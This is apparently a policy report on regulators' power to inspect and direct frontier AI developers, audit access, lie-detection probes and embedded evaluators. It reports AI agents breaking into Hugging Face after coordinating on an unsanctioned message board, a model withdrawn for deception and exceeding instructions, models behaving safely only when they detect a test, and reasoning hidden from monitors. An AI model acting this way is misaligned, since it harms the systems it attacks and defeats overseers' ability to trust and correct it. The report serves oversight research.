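# Regulatory access to AI developers' safety information and control over their engineering decisions

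## Inspecting a developer and directing its engineering: the two powers

Oversight of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) depends on two powers, which a regulator or outside auditor can hold separately or together. Inspection power is the right to obtain, examine or test what a developer knows about the safety of its models and practices. Direction power is the right to forbid, set conditions on or prescribe what a developer builds, trains, uses or releases. An official with only inspection power could read an internal test result showing that a new model can break into company networks, but could not stop its release. Direction power would let the official stop the release, but without inspection power the official would have to rely on what the company chose to disclose.

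Policy proposals usually combine the two powers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting duties to give regulators "visibility" into development, and mechanisms to secure compliance, possibly including licences to release or even develop a model. Visibility falls under inspection power, and a licence that an agency can refuse falls under direction power. The division is less clear for measures between these, because engineers build differently when they know that an inspector will look, and some binding orders leave them almost as free as before.

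### What a frontier developer does, and what it knows

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify such companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and often by revenue or spending as well. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by risk, as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Because this definition includes models that might be dangerous, many of the practices they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model is.

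A developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the network can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text and computer code. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and run evaluations on them. Evaluations test what the model can do and how far it behaves as its developer intends (its alignment). Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which people or other models try to make the system misbehave.

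Developers use safeguards to limit the harm a model can do. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, confine it to a sandbox (a closed computing environment), or run classifiers, which are separate programs that label the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity as acceptable or suspect. Developers combine these measures across training, release and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that the company's models pass through: research inside sandboxes, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment to the public. OpenAI reviews the model's safety before each move to the next stage.

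Safety information is the part of a developer's records that bears on a model's risks: test results, risk assessments, incident records, logs, model internals, and records of who decided what. It can be extensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later offered materials to four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors could receive saved versions of a model, its code, its training and evaluation data, the tools that monitor it and the technical papers that describe it, and they could talk to the staff who did the work.

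Safety frameworks and safety cases organise this material. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that such frameworks typically specify when evaluations must happen and under what conditions development should halt. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk of one system, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI held that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treated full safety cases as something it was still working towards.

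Some safety information consists of counts that only the developer can make. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) summarises three such measurements, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August. Monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by internal agents. In one week of July, safety work took 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development.

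Outsiders also cannot fill the gap by testing the products on sale. METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased models, with names like "Model 3", that only staff could use. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader with data on public models alone could argue that the pace of progress had held steady apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Even basic facts about released models can stay hidden. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of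 the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, although regulators have used it to decide which models a law covers.

Publishing a report does not close the gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made their work harder to check but argued, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full, that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Even a small numerical difference between the inside and outside views can matter. Brinsa's *Twice as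 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### The steps from reading to prescribing

An overseer can have several powers between receiving a report and dictating a design. The table lists them by how closely the overseer specifies what the developer must do.

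| Step | What the overseer may do | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Collect the notices and summaries that the developer must file | Keep the reportable facts to itself |
| Request documents | Name the records it wants | Choose which records to show |
| Enter and interview | Visit premises and question staff | Decide who speaks for the company |
| Run tests | Examine the model directly | Be the only source of results |
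| Require tests | Order the developer to carry out a named test | Leave that question unexamined |
| Recommend changes | Propose a corrective action | Nothing, though it may have to explain a refusal |
| Require a remedy | Demand a cure for a deficiency, by means of the developer's choosing | Leave the deficiency in place |
| Suspend | Halt training, use or release | Proceed until the halt ends |
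| Prescribe a design | Specify the data, architecture or safeguard | Use a different design |

Inspection power includes receiving reports, requesting documents, entering premises and running tests, however deep the access. It also includes ordering the developer to run a test, because the test produces information, though the order takes up engineers' time and the company may learn something it would have preferred not to know. A recommendation gives officials no right to forbid anything. Direction power in the strict sense starts where the developer must fix a deficiency. Officials exercise supervision when they have wide powers of both inspection and direction and choose case by case how to respond to what they find.

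The order of the steps doesn't reliably show how much each one burdens the developer. A suspension lets the developer choose how to fix the problem, but it can be far more burdensome than an order to add one safeguard. OpenAI's own decisions in August 2026 suggest how large the burden can be. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

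### Five kinds of requirement

Direction power takes different forms depending on what the rule fixes. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, acts, or produces outputs, some of which harm or benefit the public. A management-based rule fixes how the firm plans, a design rule (called technology-based in the paper) fixes the action, and an outcome standard fixes the output. For AI, the remaining forms are bans and release conditions, which determine whether an activity may happen at all.

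A ban forbids an activity outright. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring by governments, and the Italian data protection authority's initial prohibition of ChatGPT.

A release condition allows an activity once the developer has met some requirement. Developers already set such conditions for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A regulator with direction power over release would take over part of the leadership's role.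 Conditions can also apply to internal use. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has proposed a waiting period before a developer uses a frontier model internally to build its successor.

An outcome standard specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted braking system in a car, which regulators could reasonably require to pass the same test as any other brakes. Outcome standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models because the outputs that worry people are too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

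A design rule specifies the means a developer must use. Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the "statistical properties" of training data for certain systems. Coglianese and Crum also imagine a narrower rule that would require a chatbot to answer requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and document what it does. The clearest AI example is Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this duty covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists duties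 to evaluate the model, mitigate and monitor the risks, and report incidents. Such rules lead companies to produce documents like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that outcome standards work when the government can measure outputs cheaply, and that design rules work when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they favor regulating this way, because officials can still require firms to use their own knowledge. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets neither condition.

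Management-based rules vary considerably in how much they direct firms. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, though about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. American meat processors must follow their plans, and inspectors may read the plans and all records kept under them. A regulator can also write planning criteria so detailed that firms have little more flexibility than under a design rule.

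The same paper's small model of the firm's incentives bears directly on the relation between the two powers. Let C be the cost of planning, M the gain or loss from carrying out the plan's recommendations, and E(M) the firm's expectation of M before planning. The firm discovers M only after planning. The regulator sets an expected penalty P1 for failing to plan and P2 for planning without following through. The firm plans if E(M) − C is greater than −P1, and it follows through if M is greater than −P2. If planning looks unprofitable but carrying out the recommendations would be profitable, a duty to plan is enough. If carrying them out would lose the firm money, the regulator also has to enforce implementation.

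Enforcing implementation, however, changes E(M). Coglianese and Lazer describe a firm that sees a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to it, so E(M) is $100,000 and planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. They then add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. For an AI developer, "planning" would include testing a model for dangerous capabilities. If bad results can trigger an expensive order and nobody requires the test, the developer has a reason to skip the test or hide the results. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement must be accompanied by at least some planning requirement, if only to make the firm's planning transparent. Direction power therefore depends on inspection power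 to work.

### A test for control, and four cases

Comparing a developer's options before and after a rule is a more reliable way to tell which power an overseer is using than going by labels such as "reporting rule" or "safety standard". The overseer controls a decision to the extent that it removes options the developer would otherwise have, though removing an option that no developer wanted counts for little. Four invented rules show how this test works.

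The order "no release until the failure rate is below 1%" combines a release condition with an outcome standard. It blocks every model that fails more often but leaves the developer free to retrain, add filters or restrict who may use the product. If trials are independent and the test prompts are a fair sample of use, 299 consecutive trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The order's effect therefore depends almost entirely on which prompts count as a fair sample and what counts as a failure. It may block almost no models if the agency tests with ordinary questions, but every model the company has if the agency uses prompts written by determined attackers. If only one known technique reaches the target, the outcome standard is in practice a design rule requiring that technique.

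An order to install a particular classifier rules out all alternatives to that safeguard. It clearly directs the developer's engineering, but it doesn't specify the result the developer must achieve. A developer could install the classifier, release a model that still fails 5% of the time, and fully comply with the order.

A right to test is different in kind. Suppose that an agency may examine each new model for thirty days before release but cannot block the release afterwards. The developer cannot release the model during those thirty days but keeps every choice about the model itself, so this is an inspection rule. It would still change engineering. OpenAI abandoned its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because internal tests had found more deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, this was less than a month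 after the release of GPT-6 Astra. A thirty-day test would have lasted longer than the interval between versions. Developers might respond by making fewer and larger updates, or by stopping changes to a model sooner than their engineers would like. Without a time limit, the agency could go on testing indefinitely, and its right to test would amount to a power to suspend releases.

A duty to keep logs for inspectors seems even milder. On paper, it only removes the option of running a model unrecorded. Coglianese and Lazer would classify it by purpose. They treat a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers more careful, but not if it is meant only to inform outsiders. A logging duty may well do both. Complying also takes resources. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which the company adopted voluntarily, adds an estimated 20% to the compute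 used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to training it), according to Help Net Security.

Requiring a developer to keep logs that inspectors can read can constrain the design of the model. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer or act, and monitors rely on it. During training, OpenAI checks what it calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Kaplan has acknowledged that more capable pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without showing it in the text. A developer that only has to store its logs can train such a model and hand over records that explain little. If the law also requires the model's reasoning to be legible to inspectors, the developer has to give up any design that reasons mostly internally, which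 could restrict its engineering more than an order to install a classifier.

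## What audit access includes and how much an audit needs

Audit access means the materials, systems, people, time and resources that an auditor may use, and the terms of that use. Two auditors with the same right to examine a model can learn very different things if one gets a login to the public product and the other gets the training records and a month on site to read them.

### Six dimensions of access

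The six most important dimensions of audit access are what is audited, how deep the technical access goes, whom the auditor may question, how much time the auditor has, how much computing power the auditor can use, and whether the auditor may publish. A developer can grant a great deal of access on one dimension and almost none on another.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the system around it and of the company's governance. A model-level audit tests behaviour and capabilities, for instance whether classifiers still block harmful outputs when someone tries to get past them. It cannot reveal whether a thief could copy the weights. A system-level audit examines access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. It can establish that the company would notice a jailbreak (a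 prompt that defeats the safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance-level audit examines who decides on a release, what the board is told and who can override whom. It costs the least and its findings stay valid longest, but a company can pass it while its technical controls are failing. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies on file before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor therefore also needs to see what staff and systems do day to day, as well as what the policy requires of them.

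Gomez and colleagues, who draw on 2025 work by Aidan Homewood and others on outside compliance reviews, sort the information an auditor might want into four types. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports, system documentation and the design of controls. Operational information comes from staff interviews, incident records and internal test outputs. Technical information means model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code and infrastructure. It supports the strongest conclusions and does the most damage if it leaks.

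Depth describes how far into the model the auditor can look. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate values, usually log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access also covers the weights and the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while processing an input. Even full white-box access doesn't show an auditor how executives decided to release the model.

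The remaining dimensions are less technical but can determine what an audit finds. They include who chooses the interviewees, whether auditors have two days or four months, whether they have enough computing power to read every log or only a sample, and whether the company must approve what they publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers mostly settle these points in individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, which gives developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

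### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties using deep, secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI products. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released.

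Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine more of its processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they equate with current best practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

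Access should grow with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it is meant to provide. The kinds of access listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Access also has to be renewed, because a developer may change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit, and an auditor who visits once can certify very little about the following quarter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

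The levels describe how much an auditor should be able to verify. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much access an auditor needs to verify a particular claim.

### What depth adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors need deeper access to models. Evaluation awareness has since become another reason for deeper access. Some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave more safely during the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. If a model is both deceptive and aware of the test, an auditor who sees only its answers may record good behaviour that stops once the model is released.

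In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues directly compared auditors with different access in an auditing game. Each team investigated a language model with a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model) did not. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one game, and the successful team had both the weights and the training data. If the training data alone would have been enough, a developer could satisfy such an auditor without handing over the weights.

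### Exchanging access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure trade-offs of this kind. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer a single audit question from whatever the auditor is allowed to see. Then they varied three resources together:

- Access (ℓ) started with the model's final output, then added its raw scores, then its hidden layers one at a time, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input.
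- Data (n) was the number of queries the auditor could make.
- Compute (p) was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random seeds and measured its performance on unseen cases. Let P(ℓ, n, p) be the best performance they found. All the combinations with the same P form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. Suppose that P(ℓ₁, n₁, p) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p), where ℓ₁ is greater than ℓ₂ and n₁ is smaller than n₂. The auditor can then trade some access for more queries and get the same performance. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible. A resource is useless to the auditor if more of it never improves P.

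Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A records which group the person belongs to. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

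This makes sense because the gap between groups can be measured from the outputs alone. The auditor's main problem is sampling error, which access to the hidden layers does little to reduce. If an auditor averages yes-or-no predictions over n queries, half from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100.

The second task was to detect a cheating developer. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and, for half of the probe's examples, replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. They picked the most similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

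When the probe had access only to the final prediction, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05, bringing the average with access to every layer to only about 0.69. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. A regulator should probably pay more attention to this task than to the other two, since a company facing a costly order has a motive to falsify its answers. The company could also try to fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an output, but the auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

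The third task, lie detection, used four openly available language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

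Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers and 0.06 when it had some. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data thus made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

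The scores behind these averages differed widely between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma from the reply text alone but only 0.78 on Mistral, where full access added 0.21. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. A rule that fixed the level of access after trials on Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor with every resource on the list could still miss an unfamiliar form of deception. On one type, in which the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were slightly below 0.5. Extra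 transcripts slightly lowered the average score of probes with access to hidden layers, probably because the probes had learned features specific to the training lies.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a bundle of access, data and compute for each audit question, instead of a level of access alone. Their results support this, but developers have less room to trade one resource for another than the word "fungible" suggests. Extra queries are an adequate substitute for model internals if the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, and a slightly poor one if the auditor is looking for familiar kinds of lies. If the auditor suspects doctored answers and can see only predictions, extra queries do not help at all.

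A small trained probe is also a limited stand-in for an auditor. It answers one predefined question and learns from labelled examples. Real auditors rarely have a set of confirmed lies from the model they are auditing. But unlike the probe, they can follow up a strange result with a new test, ask an engineer about it, or notice that the question was wrong. Goyal and colleagues describe P as a lower bound because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. "Compute" in the experiments meant the size of the probe, which is very different from the computing power needed to run a frontier model thousands of times. The experiments also did not vary access to weights, training data, documents or staff.

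### Six days at OpenAI

Many of these missing resources were at issue in the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators gave their own account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

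The investigation was limited to seven questions that the two sides had agreed on. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test the agents were taking had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had gone on to join the attack. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned remedies were adequate, all of which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to order changes.

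The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions with their raw chains of thought, which outsiders rarely see. But they could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that took part in a break-in is a reasonable precaution, but an official entitled to query a model after an accident would need the developer to keep it usable.

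The researchers originally planned to spend two days on site. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This made the sample a poor basis for judging how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. With a strict two-day limit, the report would have been weaker, and readers would have had little way to tell.

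Compute mattered just as much. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits. OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute by the last visit. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, a single pass through all 1,300 would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

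The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, found them forthcoming, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Judged on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, though, the findings still depend in important respects on the company's statements. OpenAI itself attested that the transcripts were unredacted and said that the main model was never meant for production.

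### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are meant to remove some of these limits. The idea spread quickly after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access." Embedded evaluators can watch a training run as it happens and do not have to negotiate entry after something has gone wrong.

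On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators get the same access as a developer's own senior risk staff, including systems, data, tools and rooms, with exceptions for customers' data. They also wanted candid one-on-one conversations with staff, direct communication with the board, protection from retaliation, and several evaluating organisations rather than one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators build their work around specific safety claims, which they try to verify or falsify.

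After the incident, OpenAI took on four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) under agreements signed on 16 November. Apollo's pilot has the most detailed public terms. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering. The table compares these terms with the Forum's conditions and the Hugging Face investigation.

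| Dimension | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | Seven questions about one incident | Four claims about covert subversion |
| Depth | Same systems and data as senior risk staff | Raw transcripts, but no queries to the main model | Code, training data, reasoning traces, and queries to checkpoints |
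| People | Direct, private talks with relevant staff | Nine researchers, on request | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| Time | No fixed period | Three people, six days | Six people, four months |
| Compute | Same tools as senior risk staff | About $400,000 in free credits | Tools and compute for independent tests |
| Publication | Evaluator's editorial control, with brief and narrow redaction | OpenAI may redact non-public information | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

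Apollo's access is much wider than the Hugging Face team's, but it falls short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

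The rule about staff matters because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, auditors with a right to interview them will learn less than that right suggests.

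The number of auditors also limits how much an embedded team can review. METR placed six people at Anthropic with employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, test results and incident reports, and would have to leave some material unread. He still thought the arrangement was better than having none.

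### Whether an embedded evaluator can be independent

The more an evaluator depends on a developer for access, the harder it may be to criticise the developer. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator illustrates this concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work, and pays for the work directly. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. In its letter, the Forum says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the companies it assesses.

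*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. These critics worry more that evaluators have reached their conclusions in advance than that they will go easy on the companies.

Defenders of embedding can point out that a fully independent outsider with no access has little to evaluate. Funding from sources other than the developer also helps. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, and METR does not take payment for such assessments. Hiring several evaluators with different backgrounds and letting them publish their disagreements addresses both complaints.

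Outside funding does not entirely remove the dependence, because evaluators still need developers to invite them in. The Hugging Face investigators wrote that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of entry, which several American bills would create in some form, would considerably weaken this reason for tact.

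### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have reason to be cautious about granting access. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers with only ordinary API access have inferred features of a model's design, extracted training data and trained cheaper imitations. Deeper access exposes more information. Companies would rather prevent a leak than rely on trade-secret law, which offers some protection afterward.

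The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to view the material where it is kept. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. AI systems could also summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor must then trust the summary. Gomez and colleagues discuss tiers of access, clean rooms (controlled spaces from which the auditor removes nothing) and limits on how long or how fast someone may query a system. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR worked largely from the company's answers to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying evidence, which protected Anthropic's secrets well but meant that METR had to rely on the company's word.

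Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that existing arrangements neglect this need in particular, and explore cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. In principle, a sealed computing environment could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. That would suit a fixed benchmark better than an open-ended investigation, in which the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

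### Who decides what the public may read

In October 2026 the right to publish became the most contested term of access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

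Both companies described their demands more narrowly. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The companies feared that evaluators would carry ideas to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The first would make it harder for staff to speak freely, and the second would prevent evaluators from comparing companies.

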